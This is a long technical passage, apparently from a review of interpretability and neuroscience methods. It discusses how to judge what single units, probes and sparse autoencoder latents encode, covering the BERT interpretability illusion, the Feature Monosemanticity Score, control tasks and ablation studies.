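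The more selective cells were also better at keeping the same order of preference among the eight shapes when the size changed, which is harder to explain by a threshold alone. The correlation was 0.55, and it fell to 0.31 but remained significant after Zhivago and Arun allowed for differences in response reliability. This suggests that selective cells respond to a shape somewhat independently of its size, as a unit for a concept should.

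### Neurons whose meaning changes with the corpus

Language models provide a clear example of a label that depends on the test set. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences came from Quora questions, two samples of Wikipedia, and novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 final-layer activations that summarise it.

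Neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each collection described. The Quora sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia samples, the top sentences reported events and began with a date. In the novels, the top sentences described characters handling objects, such as taking a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Anyone who had used only one collection could have labeled the neuron confidently without seeing the other patterns.

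Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and in 14% of the random ones. But the patterns changed from one collection of sentences to another, with an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Random directions in the activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of their sets. A clear theme in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that BERT uses that neuron for anything in particular.

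Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, and a simple classifier can tell the four apart. Second, sentences with similar content lie close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction often come from the same area and share a topic. Third, people see patterns that may not be there. One annotator found patterns about three times as often as another.

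Part of the problem is taking the top ten sentences from each collection separately. Every collection has a top ten, however weakly those sentences activate the neuron. In 62% of comparisons between two collections, every top-ten sentence from one collection activated the neuron less than every top-ten sentence from the other. Using the same threshold for all the collections would have shown these differences.

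Some relations between words and neurons did hold in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences by activation into five equal groups and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In any one collection, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed this pattern, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. In all four collections, 1.9% of pairs showed it, far more than chance would produce. Most of the words involved were very common, such as "can" and "are".

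According to *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), the finding shows that none of the concepts found in single collections reflects what a neuron encodes. This is slightly overstated, since some words behaved consistently in all four collections, but it is a fair warning about labels based on top examples. In later work, some neurons did pass a test on a second corpus, including the JavaScript neuron of Dravid and colleagues. The illusion can also occur within a single collection, as with latents that are coherent only at strong activations.

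### Word form and meaning

Testing on several corpora does not help if the same misleading property occurs in all of them. In text, one such property is that the same word can have different meanings. A neuron that responds to both "a bank approved the loan" and "we sat on the river bank" looks polysemantic if each column of the response table is a meaning. But the neuron may be responding to the word "bank", in which case it has one trigger and is not evidence of superposition.

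Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the overlap between activations comes from shared words. They used 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct meanings, and compared the activations of a model's neurons on pairs of sentences of four kinds:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | Most overlap | Second most |
| Different word | Third most | Least overlap |

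In all nine models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

They divide this difference by the whole range, from the least overlap to the most. If a shared word adds $w$ to the overlap and a shared meaning adds $m$, and the two simply add up, the ratio is

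$$R = \frac{w-m}{w+m},$$

and the word's share of the total effect is $(1+R)/2$. In GPT-2, $R$ fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from about 87% to 65%. Later layers distinguish meanings better, but the word still matters more.

For individual neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa use a Sense Selectivity Index (SSI), which compares the mean responses to two meanings, A and B, of the same word:

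$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{|\mu_A-\mu_B|}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

The SSI is essentially $d'$ without its sign. If a neuron's mean response is 6 to the financial "bank" and 1 to the river bank, with a standard deviation of 2, its SSI is 2.5. Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron sense-selective if its SSI is above 2, and sense-blind if its SSI is below 0.5 and its activation is above the median. In GPT-2 and the other small models, fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective in any layer.

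These labels are uncertain because each meaning had only 5 to 15 sentences. If responses are normally distributed, about 1.3% of neurons with no real preference would exceed an SSI of 2 by chance with five sentences per meaning, and about 0.03% would with ten. A neuron with a modest real preference could also easily score below 0.5.

A low SSI also doesn't show that a neuron detects a word, because a neuron that responds to everything would have a low SSI too. Ait Hou and Hwa therefore ran a separate search, which ignored word meanings, for neurons that respond reliably to one word and much less to others. In GPT-2, 67% of these neurons were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective, which is better evidence that many neurons respond to words regardless of meaning.

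Between 18% and 36% of the sparse autoencoder latents that were active for a typical word were sense-blind. An autoencoder with four times as many latents gave nearly the same result. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is a GPT-2 latent that responded about equally to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". Its automatic label was "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". They conclude that the latent encodes word form. But it was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it cannot be detecting any particular word, and the example is better evidence that the label is wrong than that the latent detects words.

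Shared words are clearly a source of error in measuring polysemanticity, but they explain only a minority of the cases found in GPT-2. Among pairs of inputs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic, about 57% shared a word, but the test set consisted entirely of words with several meanings. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the neurons' polysemanticity scores for shared words, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer lost the label, and the average across layers was 10.4%. They consider this a lower bound because they corrected only for the 50 strongest detectors of each word.

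### Separating a concept from its surface

To find out whether a unit responds to a concept or to something that usually accompanies it, researchers need inputs that present the concept without its usual surface features, such as wording or visual appearance. They also need inputs that have those features but lack the concept.

The Halle Berry unit passed a version of both tests. It responded to her written name and to photographs of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other images of Catwoman. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron in the amygdala that responded to a picture of a banana, the smell of banana and the written word. Another neuron responded to liquorice in all three forms, but also to the smell of anise, a common ingredient of liquorice candy. Presenting the same concept in different forms can therefore show that a unit's response is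 not purely visual, but it does not rule out a related second trigger.

Many concept cells have not passed such a test, and researchers disagree about what those cells respond to. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* reports recordings from 3,173 neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus. It describes neurons that respond to a region in a space of visual features, so a cell might respond to two objects because they look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga criticise a similar study of faces because it showed each picture only once and used a low threshold for counting responses. They also argue that the responses came too late to reflect visual perception. Responses to written names are strong evidence against a purely visual explanation, but only 86 of the 314 selective units in Niediek and colleagues' study responded to both the name and the picture.

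For a language model, a researcher could test a unit labelled "deception" with four kinds of text. Suppose that one invented unit responds to the word "lie" and another to deception:

| Test text | Word unit | Deception unit |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, contains "lie" | 10 | 10 |
| Deceptive, does not contain "lie" | 0 | 10 |
| Honest, contains "lie" ("the keys lie on the table") | 10 | 0 |
| Honest, does not contain "lie" | 0 | 0 |

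If the test set contains only the first and last kinds, both units get perfect scores on the class index, precision, recall and AUROC. The second kind exposes the word unit's misses, and the third exposes its false alarms. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison for other surface properties, such as topic and style, because a unit that still responds when the word "lie" is absent may be responding to a topic such as courtrooms.

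## Decoding a concept from one unit or from many

Most of the measures so far score one unit at a time, so they can miss a concept that many units each carry weakly. To look for such a concept, researchers use decoding, in which they train a classifier to predict the concept from the responses of many units and then test it on held-out inputs.

### How weak preferences add up

The most common classifier is a linear probe. It multiplies each unit's response by a weight, adds up the products, and predicts that the concept is present if the sum exceeds a threshold. Training sets the weights and the threshold from labelled examples. A single unit used as a detector is a linear probe with only one nonzero weight.

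Suppose that each of 100 units has a mean response of 10.2 to deceptive texts and 10.0 to honest ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the units vary independently. Each unit has a contrast index of 0.01, a $d'$ of 0.2 and an AUROC of 0.56, so nobody would label it "deception". But the sum of all 100 responses has a mean of 1,020 for deceptive texts and 1,000 for honest ones. Its standard deviation is only 10, because independent variation partly cancels. The sum therefore has a $d'$ of 2 and, if the responses are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.92. In general, the best weighted sum of such independent units has

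$$d'_{\text{pool}} = \sqrt{\sum_i (d'_i)^2}.$$

| Units, each with a $d'$ of 0.2 | $d'$ of the sum | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 0.998 |

A researcher who tests the units one by one could easily miss the concept. With 100 deceptive and 100 honest texts, the measured difference for each unit has a standard error of 0.14, so only about 29 of the 100 units would show a significant preference. A probe trained on the same texts still does fairly well, even though it estimates its weights from these noisy differences. If it weights each unit by its measured difference, its expected $d'$ on new texts is about 1.6 (an AUROC of 0.88).

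Real units seldom vary independently. If every pair in the example had a correlation of 0.1, the $d'$ of the sum would fall from 2 to 0.61, and adding more units could not raise it above 0.63. If half of the units preferred honest texts instead, a probe could cancel the shared variation by subtracting their responses from those of the other half, and $d'$ would be 2.1.

This cancellation makes a probe's weights hard to interpret. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give an example with two voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures. One voxel responds differently to two classes of stimuli. The other responds the same way to both but shares the first one's noise, so the decoder gives it a large negative weight to remove that noise. Likewise, a unit could have one of the largest weights in a deception probe yet respond identically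 to deceptive and honest texts. An informative unit can also get little or no weight, because training may put the weight on another unit that is equally informative.

### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Many cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region that contributes to planning and short-term memory, have mixed selectivity. In one experiment, two monkeys had to remember two objects and their order. The first was one of four objects, and the second was one of the remaining three. The monkeys then had to recognise the sequence in some blocks of trials and recall it in others, by looking at the objects in the right order. This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. One of the 237 recorded neurons, for example, preferred a particular object in first position and responded to it more strongly in recognition blocks.

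The researchers then added noise that made each neuron's average response the same for both tasks but preserved the differences between individual conditions. No neuron was then selective for the task by the usual definition. A decoder using the whole population performed at chance early in the trial, but it could still predict the task later, with growing accuracy as the monkeys had more to remember.

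After this change, a single weighted sum cannot completely separate the two tasks, because its average is the same for both. But several weighted sums can identify the individual condition, such as "object C, then object A, recall", and the condition determines the task.

Mixed selectivity also lets a later neuron make more distinctions with a single weighted sum. Suppose one unit is 1 for object A and 0 for object B, and another is 1 for recall and 0 for recognition. No weighted sum of the two can be high for "A in recall" and "B in recognition" but low for the other two cases. Adding a third unit that is 1 only for A in recall makes this possible, because twice its response minus the other two responses is 0 in the first two cases and −1 in the others.

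There are $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, ways to sort the 24 conditions into two groups. The researchers estimated that a linear classifier could produce practically all of them from a sufficiently large population of neurons like those they recorded. With simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable, it could produce fewer than $2^8$, or 256. The estimate was lower on trials in which the monkeys made recall errors, which suggests but does not prove that the monkeys benefit from this variety.

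Other recordings show less mixing. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* found only limited mixing that a sum of separate preferences cannot explain, although there was more of it in the prefrontal cortex than in the parietal cortex. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that cells began with random mixtures of preferences and became more structured over several days of practice. The structured activity allowed fewer distinctions but helped the animals apply a learned rule to new stimuli. The share of cells with a clear single preference can therefore depend on the task and on how long the animal has practised it.

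### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

A decoder can also measure how far a concept is concentrated in one unit. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, built a score for autoencoder latents on this idea, the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS). It uses a decision tree, a classifier that sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no splits, each based on whether one latent exceeds a threshold. The calculation has three parts:

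1. **Capacity.** Train a tree on texts with and without the concept. The latent in the first split is the most informative one, and its accuracy on its own is $a_0$.
2. **Local score.** Remove that latent, train again, and record the accuracy $a_1$ of the best remaining latent. If the concept is in one latent only, accuracy should fall to chance.
3. **Global score.** Return to the full set of latents and let the tree use more and more of them, recording the accuracy $c_i$ at each of $n$ steps until it is almost perfect. If one latent is enough, the others should add nothing.

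The formulas are

$$\text{local} = 2(a_0-a_1), \qquad \text{global} = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-a_0),$$

$$\text{FMS} = a_0 \times \frac{\text{local}+\text{global}}{2}.$$

The factor of 2 scales the local score to between 0 and 1, since accuracy on balanced data should not fall below 0.5. Härle and colleagues average the scores across concepts.

Härle and colleagues give the example of a published autoencoder for a Llama 3 model. The best latent has an accuracy of 0.75. Removing it lowers the accuracy by only 0.05, for a local score of 0.10. Adding further latents raises the accuracy by 0.21 on average, for a global score of 0.79. The combined score is 0.75 × (0.10 + 0.79)/2, or about 0.33. They report 0.34, presumably because they rounded the inputs.

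The global score of 0.79 looks high but is near the bottom of its possible range. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the average gain cannot exceed $1-a_0$, and the global score cannot fall below $a_0$. With a capacity of $a_0 = 0.75$, the score must lie between 0.75 and 1.

A few invented cases show what else affects the score. They follow the short program on the project page of *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, in which the first step of the global calculation uses the best latent alone:

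| | Capacity | Local | Global | FMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect latent; the others carry nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical, perfect latents | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Two latents, each perfect for half of the concept | 0.75 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.33 |
| No latent carries any information | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The second row shows that the score penalises redundancy. A latent that responds to every cat and nothing else loses half of its score if the autoencoder contains a copy of it, although the copy does not give it a second meaning. In the third row, one latent might respond to tabbies and the other to Siamese cats. Both are monosemantic but narrower than the label "cat", and the score is about the same as in the Llama example. The last row shows that the global score can be perfect even when no latent carries the concept, because extra latents then bring no improvement.

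The score can also miss polysemanticity, because it depends on the test inputs as much as the earlier measures do. A unit that responds to both cats and cars has a capacity of 0.875 if one in four of the examples without cats shows a car. If only one in a thousand does, the unit's response to cars hardly affects the score.

Penalising redundancy makes sense when, for example, someone wants to switch off a concept by switching off one latent and needs to know whether another latent carries the same information. The name FMS is misleading, though, because the score measures how well one latent isolates a chosen concept from the rest of the autoencoder. A latent can be monosemantic however many copies it has.

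### Training a latent for each labelled concept

Härle and colleagues also propose a guided autoencoder, which reserves one latent for each labelled concept. Its training objective combines the usual reconstruction error with a term that pushes the reserved latent towards 1 when the concept is present and towards 0 when it is absent. They trained it on activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The autoencoder had 24,576 latents, of which 2,048 could be active at a time. The concepts were toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 types of private information, such as names and phone numbers.

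| | Capacity, ordinary | Capacity, guided | FMS, ordinary | FMS, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Private information | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

For all 26 concepts, the most informative latent in the guided autoencoder was the one reserved for the concept. The ordinary autoencoder needed 41 latents on average to match its accuracy, and more than 750 for some types of private information, including usernames. The improvement was smallest for toxicity. Härle and colleagues suggest that toxicity is too broad for one latent and that separate latents for concepts such as hate speech and profanity might score higher.

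The ordinary autoencoder's scores were barely above 0.25, the score for a concept that no latent carries. Its best latents carried some information, with accuracies of about 0.7, but removing them made almost no difference. The concepts were therefore spread over many latents or present in several copies.

Only the guided autoencoder learned from labels, which makes its improvement over the ordinary one less surprising. A reserved latent is close to a linear probe inside an autoencoder. Its success shows that a researcher can build one good detector for Shakespearean style, but the language model may still represent the concept across many directions.

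Härle and colleagues also tested steering. They added a reserved latent's direction to the model's activations to make the text more Shakespearean, or subtracted it to reduce toxicity and private information. Their success rate is the average of two ratings, one for whether the text had the intended property and one for grammar and coherence:

| | Toxicity | Shakespearean style | Both at once | Private information |
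|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| DiffVec, a steering vector from labelled examples | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Guided autoencoder | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The guided autoencoder had the highest success rate in three columns and tied for the highest in the fourth. But its gains over the ordinary autoencoder are much smaller in success rate than in FMS. For private information, FMS more than doubled while the success rate rose from 0.47 to 0.53. Härle and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to adjusting the steering strength according to how strongly the concept is present. That adjustment cannot explain the results in the first two columns, because their method keeps it fixed when steering a single concept.

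### Categories that need several latents

Forcing a concept into one latent may work against the way models organise their representations. Hu and colleagues examined this with sememes, the elementary components of meaning in HowNet. For each sememe, they listed the words HowNet assigns to it and searched all layers for the single latent whose activating words best matched the list, as measured by F1. They then searched for the combination of latents with the highest F1.

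A single latent recovered a sememe almost completely in only about 1% of cases. In all three models (two Gemma 2 and one Llama 3.1), most sememes needed more than six latents. Combinations of latents had a much higher F1 than the best single latents, mainly because their recall was higher, with no loss of precision. Sememes that apply to more words tended to need more latents, as one would expect if each latent covered a narrow part of a broad category.

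A search for the best combination can never do worse than the best single latent, so some of the gain could come from the search itself. Hu and colleagues found almost no correlation (between −0.03 and 0.03) between F1 and the range of layers the latents came from, so that range is unlikely to explain the gain. This check does not measure the effect of choosing several latents instead of one, which would require scoring the chosen combinations on new words. They also found by hand that some apparent errors were words HowNet should have included in a category, so the F1 scores may understate some matches.

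### From "decodable" to "represented"

A decoder tests only whether a brain region or network layer carries information about a concept. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the inference from successful decoding to representation the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and has a function in the system because of that information.

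The usual defence of the inference is that a linear classifier resembles a neuron, since both respond to a weighted sum, so a neuron could extract the same information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas agree that successful linear decoding shows that a downstream neuron with enough of the right inputs could read the information directly. Ritchie and colleagues reply that the classifier may distinguish the conditions by a difference that the brain does not use.

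A clear example comes from brain scans of people watching moving patterns. Most cells in the motion area (V5 or MT+) respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half of those in V1, the primary visual cortex. Yet in one study, a decoder was 86% accurate in V1 and only 65% accurate in the motion area. Later work traced this to a response bias that scanners can detect in early visual areas but that is absent from the motion area. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would therefore misidentify which one specialises in motion.

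Failure to decode a concept can be equally misleading. Single-cell recordings show that cells in the front of the macaque face-processing system strongly encode whose face the animal sees, but a decoder could not extract the face's identity from brain scans of the same area. Each scan measurement averages over many cells, and the code may also be in a form that a linear classifier cannot decode.

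Artificial networks avoid the scanner's problems, but even exact readings of their activations don't show why the information is there. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that pictures of a cat and a dog produce different patterns even in the retina, so a decoder could tell the two apart there, although the retina has no category for cats. The early layers of a language model also carry information about every word in the text. A probe on these layers might pick out fraud cases in a small dataset by their vocabulary, before the model has computed anything about fraud.

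A decoder can also succeed when its labels describe the information in a different form from the one the system uses. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. This worked because each decimal number corresponds to one binary number, even though the two notations are very different.

Ritchie and colleagues want researchers to combine decoding with behavioural evidence. They don't think predicting behaviour is enough, because a brain region can carry information that merely correlates with the information the brain uses, so they prefer to test a psychological model of how people make the decision. For example, such a model predicts that people categorise images faster when the images' activity patterns lie far from a classifier's boundary, and experiments have confirmed this. In artificial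 networks, intervening is a more direct way to find out whether the network uses what a probe decodes.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. With enough weights and training examples, it can memorise which label goes with which word, and its accuracy then reflects its own capacity as well as the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019).

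A control task keeps the inputs but replaces the labels with random ones. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the researcher assigns each distinct word a random part of speech, so that "dog" might count as a verb wherever it appears. The probe can do well only by memorising the assignments. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in accuracy the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

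A probe with an accuracy of 0.95 on parts of speech and 0.70 on the random labels would have a selectivity of 0.25. This selectivity compares a probe's performance on two tasks, whereas a selectivity index compares a unit's responses to different concepts. A highly selective probe can read from units that are not selective at all.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is one reason besides simplicity to prefer linear probes. The small networks were more accurate on a harder task about grammatical relations between words, and changes to their design made them more selective but slightly less accurate.

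*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a problem with Hewitt and Liang's measure of selectivity, which is the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and its accuracy on random ones. The paper's prompt-based probe was 74.48% accurate on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 percentage points below its accuracy on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain information about a random task. The objection is reasonable, because activations that identify the word "dog" contain enough information to look up the label assigned to it.

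The choice of control therefore matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so they must have detected something beyond position.

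In small artificial tasks, the separation between real and control probes can be almost complete. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes to read what a model was keeping track of in a sequence, such as whether it had seen an odd or even number of ones. For this task, control probes trained on shuffled labels had accuracies between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes reached at least 0.9997. This rules out memorisation by the probe. It does not show whether the probe reads the intended property or another one that always accompanies it, because shuffling the labels breaks their connection to both.

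### Does a probe work under new conditions?

To find such misleading properties, researchers have to change the inputs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish several levels of generalisation. A decoder that works on new recordings of responses to the same cat and dog pictures shows only that those pictures produce different patterns. If it also works on pictures of other cats and dogs, the patterns probably have something to do with the categories. Testing it on artificial images that keep only some features, such as the shape of the ears, can show which features it relies on. A deception probe needs similar tests, first on new wordings of old examples, then on new situations, and then on new kinds of deception.

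A single latent can fail this test badly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation.

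Kantamneni and colleagues also found latents that predicted labels through spurious correlations. One distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, AI text was more likely to end in a full stop and human text in a space. Another latent, active on strings of numbers, predicted whether a headline dated from the Obama administration with an AUROC of 0.78.

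### Latents against linear probes

If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe trained on a few well-chosen latents should need fewer examples and learn fewer accidental patterns than one trained on all the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks with activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activations differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations.

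Reporting the best test result from many methods would favour whichever side had more methods. The researchers therefore used validation data to choose a method for each task, first from the five ordinary classifiers and then from a larger set that included the latent probes, and compared the two choices on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose a latent probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. Latents also did not help with as few as two training examples or with heavily unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons, ordinary linear probes were better on average when the training data had wrong labels, and on eight datasets where the test inputs differed from the training inputs in language or style.

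Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for latents on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline could explain it. Latent probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both read only the last token. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also combine information from the whole text, so most of the apparent advantage came from reading more tokens.

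In one case, a single latent did outperform probes. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority judgement of three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels. On these sentences, a latent for ungrammatical text matched the majority judgement more often than the probes did. The probes had been trained on the faulty labels, which played no part in training the latent. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that an ordinary probe could also reveal the labelling errors.

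Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 for a task more relevant to safety, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They used a chat version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The training data included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that quote harmful text, for instance to ask for a word count. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless requests.

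A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the final test. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the final test. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of that gap.

Part of the reason is that the autoencoder discards information. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on its reconstructions instead of the original activations, the AUROC fell by only 0.002 on new examples of the familiar kind, but by 0.048 on the final test. Their other explanations are harder to tell apart. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn the right concepts.

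The latents also helped the linear probe by revealing a flaw in the data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the most informative latents responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so the researchers corrected the data before the final comparison. Without this correction, the linear probe might have relied on question marks and done worse on new inputs. The researchers still consider autoencoders useful for finding such flaws, but their team decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

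In AxBench, Wu and colleagues also found that linear probes had a higher AUROC than the best latents, though by a smaller margin. Even a good latent probe is weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned the model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues chose the best latent for each concept and found that autoencoders with partly frozen, random components were about as accurate as fully trained ones. They attribute this to chance matches, like those among Shen's random directions.

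The comparison somewhat favors the linear probe, which learns from labels and can combine every dimension, while the autoencoder learns without labels for the concepts a researcher will look for. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) makes this point about a model trained on particle detector data. A linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of a particle with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the paper's tests for this property. Someone who had looked only for a selective latent could have wrongly concluded that the model carried no information about these errors.

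## Interventions: whether the model uses what the unit carries

All the measures so far come from observing a network. To find out whether the network uses a unit's activity, a researcher has to change that activity and check whether the output changes.

### How a unit can track a concept that nothing reads

Suppose a researcher adds a small amount $\alpha$ of a direction $\mathbf{v}$ to a layer's activations. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in those activations, and let $\mathbf{r}$ weight the outputs by how strongly they express the concept. The expression of the concept then changes by about

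$$\alpha\,\mathbf{r}^{\top} J\,\mathbf{v}.$$

The first-order effect is zero if nothing downstream responds to $\mathbf{v}$ ($J\mathbf{v}=0$), or if the outputs change only in ways unrelated to the concept. A response table contains no information about $J$ or $\mathbf{r}$, so a unit can have perfect selectivity, precision and recall for a concept and still have no effect on how the model handles it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) splits this kind of effect into the three factors in its title and reports that capacity predicts the effects of interventions.

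Neuroscientists have a well-known candidate for such activity in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of monkeys. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving and answers with an eye movement, LIP cells track the decision as it forms. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, temporarily silenced LIP and found no effect on the monkeys' choices. *Dr. Alex Huk publishes in Nature*, a summary from UT Austin, where the researchers worked, suggests that decision-related signals may sometimes reflect secondary processes. Later LIP experiments, described below, complicate this conclusion.

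### Ablation, steering and swapping

Ablation removes a unit's activity, and steering sets it to a chosen value. Suppose that unit X responds at 10 to deceptive text and at 0 to honest text, and that a later stage normally produces the same two values. The result of each intervention depends on how the later stage computes its output:

| The later stage's output | Deceptive text, X ablated | Honest text, X set to 10 |
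|---|---|---|
| Equals X | 10 → 0 | 0 → 10 |
| Equals a copy of X and ignores X | stays 10 | stays 0 |
| Is the larger of X and a copy | stays 10 | 0 → 10 |
| Is the smaller of X and a copy | 10 → 0 | stays 0 |

Ablation tests whether X is necessary for the output, and steering tests whether it is sufficient. In the third row X is sufficient but not necessary, and in the fourth it is necessary but not sufficient. X's row in the response table is the same in all four cases.

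In swapping, which interpretability researchers usually call activation patching, the researcher records the unit's activity while the model processes one text and inserts it while the model processes another. Inserting the value from the honest text while the model processes the deceptive one tests necessity, and the reverse tests sufficiency. If the two texts differ only in whether an invoice is genuine, any change in the output must come from that difference. The inserted value is also one that the unit takes without intervention.

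None of these interventions shows that a unit's effect is specific unless the researcher also measures outputs that should not change. For example, ablating a unit that the model needs for grammar would eliminate deceptive replies, but it would also eliminate all other coherent replies.

The effect of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Zero is the usual choice, but a unit with steady background activity may never be at zero. Using the unit's average instead keeps whatever is common to all inputs. In an image classifier, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their averages did significantly more damage than setting them to zero, so they used zero throughout.

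### The dispute over selective units in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time in three networks and compared the increase in test loss with each unit's class index. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units did less harm. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, ablating selective units was no more harmful than ablating others. They concluded that highly selective units may even harm performance, and that studying them may be a misleading way to understand a network.

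Morcos and colleagues also report that selectivity rises with depth and that ablations in early layers do more damage. Those two facts alone would produce a negative correlation between selectivity and ablation damage across the whole network. When they analysed each layer separately, they found that most of the effect came from the early layers, and they found no correlation in later layers.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single-unit ablations but also measured accuracy for each class. Their main example is a unit that responds to beds, in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 types of scene. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy for youth hostels by 23 percentage points and for bedrooms by 15. Ablating a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by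 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablation lowered accuracy for some class by over 10 points.

These numbers are compatible because overall accuracy is the average over classes. An average drop of 0.2 points over 365 classes adds up to a net loss of roughly 70 points, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. Removing a more class-selective unit tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it tended to reduce accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

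Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, for the same reason that picking a preferred concept inflates a selectivity index. Each class had 200 test images. If an ablation switched 5% of predictions at random, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, the worst class would still lose nearly 5 points of accuracy by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by ablating random directions in the layer instead of units, and the worst-hit classes lost less. The specialisation of units is therefore real, although the size of the largest drops is uncertain.

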